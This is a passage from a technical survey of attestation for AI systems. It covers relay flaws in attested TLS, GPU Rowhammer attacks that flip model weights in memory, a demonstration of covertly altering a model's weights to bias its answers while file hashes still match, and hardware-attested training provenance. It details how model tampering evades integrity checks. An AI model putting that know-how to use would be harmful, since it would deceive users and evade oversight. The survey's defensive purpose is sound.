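Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, an account by the makers of one affected product, lists four vulnerable implementations:

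- Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing on AI workloads;
- Meta's Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp;
- Contrast, from Edgeless Systems;
- a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium.

The public vulnerability record is narrower. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists only Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a publication date of 26 March and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The attack requires local access and is difficult to carry out, but if it succeeds, the attacker can read and change data. The record offers no complete workaround, but recommends keeping firmware up to date, checking every field in the report and, where possible, using certificates from a recognised authority at both ends.

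In July, Sardar listed five further vulnerabilities still in private disclosure, three of them with a severity of 9.1.

### Binding evidence to a shared secret

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, Sardar argues that evidence remains open to relay unless a TLS exporter binds it to the connection. An exporter is a value that both ends derive from the secret they agreed on in the handshake. The machine would include it in the signed evidence:

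report data = hash(nonce, exporter value)

A toy version of the key agreement shows why this helps. Each party picks a private number, raises 5 to that power and publishes the remainder after division by 23. Each then raises the other's public number to the power of its own private number and again keeps the remainder, which gives both parties the same secret. In this example, Alice's private number is 6, Mallory's is 13 and Grace's is 15.

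| Connection | Public numbers | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Grace, directly | 8 and 19 | 2 |
| Alice and Mallory | 8 and 21 | 18 |
| Mallory and Grace | 21 and 19 | 7 |

In a relay, Grace's machine would sign a value derived from 7, but Alice's client would expect one derived from 18 and refuse the connection. Mallory could not make the two values match if the numbers were of realistic size.

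This check needs the exporter value, which is available only after the two ends have agreed on their keys. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 that attestation should follow the handshake. This order also suits a server that must renew its evidence during a long connection.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead binds the evidence to the server's public number for the current connection, which is 19 in the toy example. This works without changes to the TLS library. Alice's client would have received 21 from Mallory, so it would reject the evidence. The method relies on approved software inside the virtual machine to create the matching private number and keep it there.

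If Mallory could steal that private number during the connection, even an exporter would not help, because Mallory could forward every message unchanged and decrypt the traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that leaking such session data requires a physical attack. After SKYFALL, that assumption is safe only for machines with the necessary patches. The paper's remedy is to prove which organisation owns the machine, so that a client can reject one outside the expected provider. This addresses diversion. An exporter alone cannot, because Alice's client would share a valid secret with the wrong machine.

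### The IETF's response

The IETF set up a separate working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. Sardar, who argued for creating it, describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. Including formal analysis is sensible, because a formal model exposed a problem in the earlier draft that its reviewers had missed.

The SEAT working group has not settled the design. The original draft was withdrawn, and a successor changed the binding and added attestation after the handshake. *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft by Sardar and colleagues that does not represent the IETF's position, argues that the new binding still permits relays because it contains no shared secret. Attestation after the handshake might prevent relays, but then there is little reason to accept the extra complexity of attesting during the handshake as well. The draft also notes that some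 candidate bindings fall outside SEAT's charter. Sardar has promoted the competing design, so the group needs other people to check the analysis, which they can do with the published ProVerif files.

Van Lare (2026), an engineering executive at the confidential computing company Anjuna, objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* to reports that the flaw breaks confidential computing as a whole. Van Lare places the flaw in the binding between evidence and connection, not in the hardware root of trust. Anjuna sells a product that it says already avoids the flaw, but the distinction is correct. Alice still loses the patient's record, however, because the sound root of trust attests to a different machine from the one she is connected to.

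### How a repair reaches the evidence

A patch normally protects the person who installs it. In confidential computing, the suspected attacker may be the operator, who can decline to install it. The customer is protected only once the verifier rejects unpatched machines.

AMD's reports include version numbers for the firmware that SEV-SNP depends on. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, lists the lowest version with the fix for each server processor family. The values below are in decimal.

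| Processor family | Fix released | Lowest safe version |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 29, plus a separate flag for the fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

AMD published this bulletin on 14 April 2026, 139 days after it released the fix for the EPYC 9005. A customer who learned the required version from the bulletin would have accepted vulnerable machines until then. Keeping the flaw private gave honest operators time to install the fix, but left customers unable to tell which operators had installed it.

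The verifier's owner then has to choose when to enforce the new minimum. Enforcing it immediately shuts out honest operators whose server makers have not yet shipped the update, but waiting lets a dishonest operator keep passing attestation. A key broker that checks only at launch prolongs the problem, because a machine that already has its key can keep running after the minimum rises. WCM's renewals would prevent this if the broker checked the patch level at each renewal.

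Severity scores are a poor guide to these deadlines. AMD scored Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10, and the scoring system lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator privileges, which a cloud operator already has. A policy that required fixes only for flaws scored 7 or above would not have covered Fabricked, even though it let the operator forge attestation.

Version numbers also have to show when firmware has been downgraded. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) warns that rolling firmware back could reopen a flaw that AMD patched in 2024. That attack needs physical access, but a verifier has to detect old firmware whatever the method of attack. AMD added a flag for this fix to the platform information, so a verifier has to check the flags as well as the version numbers.

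The remedy for TEE.fail is to revoke the stolen signing key's certificate, which takes effect only when the verifier fetches the updated revocation list. Revocation does not help against Mior, for the same reason it does not help against DDRop. When a model server is repaired, a new reference value must replace the old one. Fixing a relay flaw also requires Alice to update her client, because the client checks whether the evidence belongs to its connection.

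None of these steps protects a secret that has already leaked. A disk key stolen through SKYFALL still decrypts a copied disk after the server gets its new microcode, so the owner also has to replace any keys that the vulnerable machine held.

### Requirements that a laboratory could test

A standard for attested AI systems should require chip makers to publish minimum versions and flags in a form that verifiers can load automatically. Hundreds of vulnerabilities in one week are too many for each customer to translate into rules by hand. The standard should also set a deadline for enforcing each new minimum, based on what a hostile operator could do with the flaw. Until that deadline, the attestation result should identify the missing fix as well as the overall status.

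The standard needs to set a maximum age for the revocation list that a verifier uses and specify what happens when the verifier cannot get a new one. Refusing the machine is safer, but an outage at the chip maker could then stop a hospital's model. A short, fixed grace period would be a reasonable compromise for renewals, but not for a first key release. The standard should also specify how soon a machine loses access after a revocation.

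The binding between evidence and connection has to be mandatory. *FIDO UAF*, a standard for logging in without a password, made a similar binding optional. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) found that a server could also accept a binding to the wrong connection, and showed how an attacker could impersonate a legitimate user on eBay's open-source implementation. An attested AI service should bind its evidence to the connection's shared secret and separately prove which organisation runs the machine. A laboratory can test the first requirement by relaying one machine's evidence through another, and the second by diverting the client to an approved image run by the wrong provider. The client should refuse to send data in either case.

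## GPUHammer: one changed bit in a verified model

A client that has checked both the machine and the connection can still get answers from an altered model. The signed evidence may include a hash of the weights, but that hash covers only the file that the serving program loaded, and the program computes every answer from a copy in the GPU's memory. If one bit of that copy changes later, the file on disk and the evidence still match their reference values, so nobody will notice without hashing the copy again. Restarting the program loads a fresh copy, which repairs the model and erases the trace of the change.

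In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto describe flipping single bits in the 48-gigabyte memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. One flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to less than 0.1%.

### Changing a bit by reading its neighbours

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row, which the A6000 does about every 22 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes, it can disturb a nearby cell enough to change its bit. An attacker's program can therefore change a bit in someone else's memory while reading only its own. Engineers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in the main memory of ordinary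 computers for more than a decade.

The Toronto team had to solve several problems to do this on a GPU. NVIDIA does not publish which addresses lie in which rows, so the team worked it out from small differences in how long reads took. A single stream of reads opened only about 100,000 rows per refresh period, so the team ran many streams in parallel and reached nearly 500,000. The memory also has a defence that detects frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. This defence failed once the team hammered 17 or more rows in a bank (a block of memory that operates separately), so it seems to track only 16 rows per bank.

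Flipping a bit required opening one memory row at least 12,300 times within a refresh period. The team found eight bits it could flip across four banks.

### The arithmetic of a flipped bit

The damage depends on which bit of a weight changes. The models in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

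weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

A weight of 0.046875, for example, has e = 10 and f = 512. The table shows what happens when one of its bits changes from 0 to 1.

| Bit flipped | e | f | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 512 | 0.046875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 10 | 513 | 0.046906 |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 10 | 576 | 0.048828 |
| Highest exponent bit | 26 | 512 | 3,072 |

The last flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. With 1,000 inputs of 1 and 1,000 weights of 0.046875, the total is about 47. If one of those weights becomes 3,072, the total is about 3,119, and later parts of the network receive a number almost unrelated to the picture.

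The team tested four of its bit flips on five standard image models. Two changed the highest exponent bit and two changed fraction bits. This table compares one flip of each kind, with accuracy measured as how often the model's first guess is correct.

| Model | Undisturbed | Highest exponent bit flipped | Lowest fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
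| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The models sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The figures show the most damaging of 50 attempts, each placing a different weight on the vulnerable bit in memory. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model, but with this exponent flip, eight were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

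The attack did little to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips landed on the highest exponent bit. The team did not test a language model, but many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format. Its highest exponent bit is in the same position, so the same flips would hit it. Because bfloat16 has eight exponent bits instead of FP16's five, the flip would multiply a weight by 2^128.

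### Who could carry it out

The attacker only needs to run ordinary programs, without administrator rights, on the same GPU as the victim. Some cloud systems let several customers take turns on one GPU, by default for a quarter of a second each, and keep their data in memory between turns. The attacker first finds a vulnerable bit in its own memory, then frees the memory containing it. In the experiment, the victim's software used a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately, so the model's weights were placed in the memory the attacker had freed.

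Confidential computing blocks this version of the attack because it assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's feature for partitioning a GPU also blocks it by keeping customers out of each other's memory banks. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. GPUHammer therefore did not demonstrate an attack that works on the hospital's H100 in confidential mode. The experiment matters for attestation because it changed a model without altering its file or serving program.

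### Error-correcting memory and its cost

*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes GPUHammer as a flaw that no software patch can fix, but turning on error-correcting code (ECC) can stop the original attack. Memory with ECC stores extra bits that let it repair any single flipped bit in a small block and detect two.

A toy code that stores every bit four times behaves the same way. If 0000 becomes 0100, the majority restores the 0. If it becomes 0110, the tie reveals an error but not the original value. If it becomes 0111, the majority is wrong, and the code changes the one remaining correct bit to 1.

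Real ECC is much more compact, but on the A6000 it still takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that it reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It is off by default on cards like the A6000, which use GDDR6 memory. The A100, H100, B100 and consumer RTX 5090 have error correction built into their memory chips and switched on by default.

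A model owner who rents a GDDR6 card should turn on ECC and accept the slowdown, since without it the weights are open to tampering by anyone who shares the GPU. But customers cannot always turn it on. The Toronto group later rented three types of GPU from a cloud provider that did not offer the option.

### The attacks of 2026

Three attacks published in 2026 went beyond ruining a model's accuracy. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge flip bits in the GPU's page tables, the same kind of record that DDRop attacked on Intel servers. An altered entry can give the attacker's program access to the rest of the GPU's memory and, from there, the host's. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the GeForge attack ended with full control of the host machine. An attacker with that access could change chosen weights to chosen values instead of depending on where a random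 flip lands.

One defence is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the GeForge attack works only with the IOMMU off, but the GPUBreach attack works even with it on. Google paid GPUBreach's discoverers just $600, which heise online takes as a sign that Google saw little danger in the attack. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of 25 tested GPUs with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 resisted.

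ECC stopped all of these attacks because they caused too few bit flips for two or three to fall in the same block. Lin, Qu and colleagues in the Toronto group then removed that limit in *GPUThor* (2026). They explain that earlier attacks divided their accesses equally between the rows beside the target and decoy rows used to divert the memory's defence. GPUThor concentrates on the rows beside the target, opening them about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

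| Attack on the A6000 | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Stopped by ECC |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | No |

With ECC on, GPUThor hammered four banks of an A6000 and caused 94 errors that the memory detected but could not repair, about one per hour of hammering. Each one crashed the GPU, which then had to be reset. Another error was silent because the memory handled three flipped bits in one block as a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit.

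Detected errors are dangerous too, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, and programs can use the corrupted data in that time. The group used both kinds of error to take over the host, although the detected kind worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The group did not alter a model, but the attack let it write anywhere in the GPU's memory, including where a model's weights would be.

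GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested GPUs that use HBM, the stacked memory in the H100, or on newer GDDR6 cards. That is reassuring for the hospital but not conclusive, because the error correction in those chips can also fail when several bits flip together. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row opens. Both need new hardware, and stronger codes would use more memory and bandwidth.

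### A model that still seems to work

Users would soon notice a model that scores 0.1%, but they would be much less likely to notice one that answers normally except on a few subjects. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of the second case, made in partnership with NVIDIA. Its announcement, Garland's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), says the compromise affected a model's reasoning "while remaining outside the visibility of traditional security controls."

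A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes two tests. In one, researchers altered a model's weights remotely so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users see no sign of it. The company used NVIDIA's platform but said that other makers' hardware has the same problem.

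These changes did not depend on Rowhammer. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), explains that any "sufficiently privileged component" can change a model in memory after the usual checks have finished. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among these components and names the host machine as the easiest target. The report also warns that a biased coding model could write software with weaker security checks.

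That privilege requirement limits what the tests show. An intruder who controls the host of an unprotected server could often rewrite the answers directly. Altering the weights is attractive mainly because it leaves the model file and the serving program unchanged, so tools that inspect those find nothing. Two examples also show only that such changes are possible, not how reliably an attacker could produce a particular answer without damaging others.

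Both partners have products to sell. Eclypsium (2025) offers continuous monitoring of the hardware and firmware in AI data centres, and it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups ten months before the demonstration. NVIDIA was promoting its own new security platform. According to 何, two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, which is some protection against exaggeration.

NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. This is largely true for the hospital's server, because the H100's firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory. The firewall would not stop an attacker who had taken over the kernel or driver inside the virtual machine, because both need access to that memory. The protection must also be switched on, which a customer can confirm only from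 signed evidence.

### Evidence about the copy in use

A standard should therefore require the serving system to measure the weights again while the model runs. The repeated checks that Spina and colleagues propose cover the kernel, programs and connections, so they would not detect an altered weight. The model owner could publish a separate hash for each block of the weights so that the system doesn't have to hash them all at once.

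Suppose a 70-gigabyte model has 1,000 blocks and the system checks one per second in an unpredictable order. A full pass takes about 17 minutes. An attacker who altered one block for a minute and then restored it would have about a 6% chance of being caught. Checking ten blocks per second would raise that to about 60% but take more of the GPU's time. The standard should set the longest permitted interval and leave the method to the operator.

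The reliability of this check depends on what runs it as well as how often it runs. The serving program can detect flips caused by another customer on the same GPU, but an intruder who controls the driver could give the program clean copies of the weights to hash. A check by the GPU's own security processor would be harder for the intruder to defeat, though it would need the chip maker's support. Re-measurement can also cover a system prompt or an adapter (a small set of extra weights), since both have an approved version to compare against, but not the intermediate results of a conversation, which are different every time.

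The signed evidence should also state the type of memory, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and whether other customers share the GPU. A verifier could then refuse an A6000 with ECC off. GPUs also count the errors they correct, and a sudden rise can reveal hammering. A low count is less informative, because Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and silent errors do not trigger the GPU's replacement of damaged rows.

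Finally, a laboratory should test what a system does when its memory fails, as well as how it handles the hostile inputs covered in the section on Attestable Audits. It could flip bits in a running copy of the model and record whether the system detects the change, how long that takes and what answers it gives meanwhile. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single flips, so the laboratory can try only a sample. It should also make small, deliberate changes that alter a few answers but leave the model's overall accuracy intact, because a simple limit on the size of weights would catch the jump to 3,072 but miss a careful change like Eclypsium's. To pass, the system would have to detect these deliberate changes within the permitted interval and stop answering.

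## PAL*M: hardware evidence about how a model was trained

The checks described so far compare a model with an approved version. Whoever approves that version may want to know what data and code produced it, but they cannot learn this from a hash of the finished weights.

### What a signed model file leaves out

A signature on a model file shows who published those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. OpenSSF says its Model Signing scheme, which WCM can link to, is meant to work for models of any format and size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which the publisher signs. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

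A company could claim that it trained a medical model only on records from consenting patients, but it could sign a model trained on stolen records just as easily. OpenSSF acknowledges that when someone uploads a model to a public hub, nothing indicates that the model matches what its developers intended to train. The group plans to add training data sources to the signature format, but a signed list of sources would still be only the signer's claim.

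A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, has the same weakness. It helps a buyer find out, for example, which models used a dataset that turned out to be faulty. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of such a list for AI, to be used alongside those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary, but according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the IETF that two common formats for these lists record a model's history but offer no cryptographic way to verify it.

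Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose producing the record while the work happens. Each stage, such as preparing data or training, runs in a TEE. Software in the TEE hashes the stage's inputs and outputs and signs a record, which also includes the hash of each input's own record. A verifier can then trace a finished model back through every stage, using a public log that nobody can edit. The prototype added less than 8% to the time needed to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, by training it further on new data. But its hardware evidence did not cover GPUs.

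### Laminator and its limits

Atlas shows that a model went through the expected stages. Property attestation provides evidence of a specific fact about a model or dataset, such as a test score. A protected machine performs an operation, hashes the inputs and outputs, and has its hardware sign the result. The verifier can check the hashes without seeing the data or the weights.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this to model cards, the short documents that describe a model's training data, test results and limitations. Developers normally write these themselves, and readers have to trust that they are accurate. Laminator runs a small measuring program inside an Intel SGX enclave, and its signed output can fill in part of the card. This output could show a regulator the proportion of women in a private dataset, or show a customer that a particular model produced a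 particular answer.

The attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, but the training was slow because it ran entirely on a CPU inside one enclave. A network with 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews. The smallest language model in the later PAL*M fine-tuning tests has 3.8 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many.

Large datasets are another obstacle. Laminator hashes each file while loading it into protected memory, but a language model's dataset can exceed 800 gigabytes. Training software usually leaves such a dataset on disk and fetches records in random order. The host controls the disk, so it could supply the approved records for an initial hash and different ones during training. Hashing the records as they arrive would detect the substitution, but an ordinary running hash depends on their order, so it would change with every shuffle.

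### What the hardware signs

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, address both problems. The group, which includes several of Laminator's authors, uses a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX together with an NVIDIA H100. An attested operation works like this:

1. A requester names the operation and its inputs and supplies a challenge. The inputs can be private data that the model's developer already holds.
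2. The virtual machine hashes the inputs as it reads them.
3. It runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, then hashes the outputs.
4. It uses the free field of the TDREPORT to tie together the operation, the challenge, the hashes and the GPU's own attestation.
5. Intel's quoting enclave turns the report into a quote that anyone can check later.

The evidence ties together different things depending on the operation:

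| Operation | What the evidence ties together |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The original dataset and the cleaned one |
| Attribute distribution | A dataset and a statistic about it |
| Training | The dataset, model design, settings and trained model |
| Fine-tuning or quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) | The starting model, settings, any new data and the resulting model |
| Evaluation | The model, the test questions and the score |
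| Inference | The model, the question, the answer and any earlier conversation |

A verifier can join these records by matching hashes. If the fine-tuned model has the same hash as the model in the evaluation record, the score applies to that fine-tuned model. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, identifies two reasons hashes may not match. First, developers usually preprocess a dataset before training, which changes its hash. The preprocessing record links the original dataset to the processed one. Second, public reference values rarely use the special hash that PAL*M needs for data on disk. The virtual machine can compute both kinds of hash from the same dataset and attest that they belong together.

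The verifier may check the evidence months later and cannot supply a nonce in advance, so the challenge normally comes from a timestamp. This lets a developer run an operation many times and publish only the best result. For attested answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces with expiry times or ask for evidence of a whole conversation.

### A hash that ignores the order of records

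For data on disk, the virtual machine uses an incremental multiset hash. It hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, then multiplies the results:

dataset value = h(1, d1) × h(2, d2) × … × h(n, dn) mod q

Here d1 is the first record, h is a hash function and q is a large prime number. The machine keeps only the running product. Shuffling the records does not change the final value, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

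Suppose a dataset has three records: 4, 7 and 2. Instead of a real hash, we multiply each record's position by 10 and add the record, which gives 14, 27 and 32. Let q be 101.

| What the machine reads | Product | Remainder after division by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1, 2, 3 | 14 × 27 × 32 | 77 |
| The same records in the order 3, 1, 2 | 32 × 14 × 27 | 77 |
| Record 2 changed from 7 to 8 | 14 × 28 × 32 | 20 |
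| Contents of records 1 and 3 exchanged | 12 × 27 × 34 | 7 |

In the second row, the training program chose a different order. In the last row, the host swapped the contents of records 1 and 3 when answering requests for them. The positions make this swap detectable. Without them, the product would be 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 in both cases, and a host could influence the model by controlling which examples it was trained on first.

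The toy version is not secure. A host could replace 4 and 7 with 8 and 1 and still get 77, because 18 × 21 equals 14 × 27. The real system uses the SHA-256 hash function and a prime of 2,048 bits. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that to substitute a record unnoticed, a host would have to find two different collections with the same value, which should be infeasible with numbers of that size.

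The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, so a run that skips or repeats records will not match the reference value. For partial reads, the paper suggests a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a program check each record separately. The number of steps per check grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each check on a dataset of 74 million records would take about 27 steps.

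### What the prototype cost to run

The team trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus, a collection of 74 million records of text from unpublished novels. It also fine-tuned, tested and ran three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-Mini. As a baseline, the team did the same work in the same protected machine without the extra hashing and attestation.

The table shows the results with datasets on disk. The last five rows are for Llama, which had the highest overhead of the three models in the evaluation and inference tests.

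| Operation | Baseline | With attestation | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution, all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 73.9% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60.4% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on about 52,000 instructions | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization (no dataset) | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
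| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| A single prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, which is slightly too low. The paper divides the added time by the new total instead of the baseline, which makes every percentage smaller. Even by that measure, the overhead was 11.24% for the MMLU test and 11.39% for the chat session. The overhead is still modest for training and fine-tuning, the operations that matter most for provenance.

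Hashing a record from disk took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, regardless of the operation. This added little to fine-tuning Llama, which took 311 milliseconds per record, but it mattered more for computing a statistic, which took less than 4. The statistic only has to be computed once per dataset. The single prompt was slow because the machine had to hash Llama's 15 gigabytes of weights for one answer. In a chat session, that hashing time is spread over many answers.

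When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the machine could use one ordinary hash, and attestation added less than 3% overhead to every dataset and training operation. The tests also measured the overhead of reading from disk, but no dataset required it, since the largest used 5.5 of the machine's 128 gigabytes. Hashing a billion records at 2.4 milliseconds each would take one processor core about 28 days, though several cores could share the work because their partial products can be multiplied together. An alternative based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47%, but the simple version the team tried is suitable only for public data because its running time depends on the records.

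GPT-2, the only model the team trained from scratch, is also tiny by current standards. Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs at once. The multiset hash could combine values from many machines, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the other problems of attesting training across machines, including what to do about a corrupted machine, to later work. The results therefore support attested fine-tuning on a single GPU much better than they support attested training of a frontier model.

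### What the formal verification covered

The team used the Tamarin Prover, a tool similar to ProVerif, to check the protocol in four cases: data in memory or on disk, each with public or private outputs. In all four models, an attacker who controlled the host and the network could not get a verifier to accept a forged quote, a false output or an input that the virtual machine had not loaded. Private outputs also stayed secret. The team proved one step by hand, the link between the multiset hash and the records that the machine read.

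The model treats the CPU and GPU as a single trusted unit and does not cover an operator who reassigns the GPU. As in the hospital example, the evidence is only as reliable as the virtual machine's code for checking the GPU. The Tamarin analysis covered the protocol but not the Python program that implements it, so a bug in that program could still produce a false record.

PAL*M's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels. PAL*M relies on ordinary TDX quotes, so somebody with a signing key stolen through TEE.fail could attest that any model came from any dataset. This exclusion matters more here than in the hospital's case, because the verifier doubts the developer's account of its own training and the developer may own the server. For claims with serious legal or safety consequences, a verifier should require training to take place in a data centre the developer does not control,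 with evidence of the machine's location.

### The right data can still be bad data

Even a perfect record shows only which dataset the machine used. If someone poisoned the dataset before its first hash, every later hash will still match. The hashes will also match if the data is inaccurate or the developer had no right to use it. An attested statistic is only as reliable as the data behind it. If a developer filled in patients' ages at random, the hardware would still attest the resulting age distribution.

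Duddu and colleagues rely on trusted certifiers for facts that a computer cannot work out from the data, such as where it came from. This works well for a public dataset, since anyone can examine it and publish its hash. With private medical records, someone outside the company has to inspect the data or the paperwork behind it, so attestation cannot entirely replace an auditor with access. But with attestation, the auditor can inspect the dataset once and then use its hash to confirm that the company trained on the same version.

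Programs can do some of the inspection. Laminator can attest any property that a Python script can compute, so a script could count the test questions that also appear in the training data, since this overlap would inflate the test score. The verifier then needs a reason to trust the script. In Laminator's design, an outside endorser approves each measuring program for particular claims, although the prototype used a fixed list.

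The starting model needs the same scrutiny. A fine-tuning record includes that model's hash, but if the model came from a public hub without a training record, there is no evidence of how it was originally trained. A backdoor from that training could survive every attested step that followed. A standard should require developers to state where the attested training begins and who certified each dataset, so that people don't assume the evidence covers all of the training when it may cover only the last few hours.

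### Watching the operation run

PAL*M records the software that the virtual machine started with and the hashes that this software reports. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library during the run could make the software replace the weights after hashing them, or send a question to a smaller, cheaper model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system meant to detect such tampering.

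EVOLVE's compiler tool rewrites a program so that a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware checks most of its writes to memory and every jump to an address chosen at run time. The monitor allows only the requested operation to write the answer. It keeps four flags, which record whether the operation started and finished and whether any forbidden write or jump occurred. The hardware signs the flags with the input and output, and the verifier rejects the answer unless all four flags are 1.

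The prototype ran small classifiers on a CPU. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks, though the largest increase was under 2 milliseconds. The team formally verified the functions that make the monitor's decisions, but not the whole monitor. EVOLVE cannot yet protect a large language model, because its monitor does not track what a GPU writes to its own memory and NVIDIA's drivers require an operating-system kernel that the design doesn't support.

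### Private training on GPUs without protection

Many organisations still train on GPUs, such as the A100, that don't support attestation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a protected CPU to supervise these GPUs and to certify differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. Training software provides this guarantee by capping each record's influence on every update and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim it was added.

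In their September 2026 design, the GPU calculates the updates, while the protected CPU keeps the model, adds the noise and recalculates a random sample of the GPU's work. This recalculation is related to the replay method in the next section. On language-model tasks, the design took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training, while training entirely on the protected CPU took 8 to 9.2 times as long. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted hardware, but their overhead can exceed 1,000 times even for small models.

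The sampling is likely to catch a company that cheats often, but it can miss a few false updates, so Ge and colleagues measured how much a company could gain from them. With 50 false updates (less than 1% of the steps in the language-model runs), the best of three attacks improved results by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. Tests that try to identify people in the training data showed no measurable increase in leakage.

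Those attacks aimed to make a better model. The paper's worst-case calculation shows that a trainer who instead used the false updates to expose one particular person could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. Ge and colleagues argue that a company seeking accuracy has little reason to do this. That is a fair assumption about a company cutting corners, but a patient whose record is in the dataset also needs protection from an employee with a different motive, which the certificate does not guarantee.

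## Training Witnesses: checking a training run by replaying parts of it

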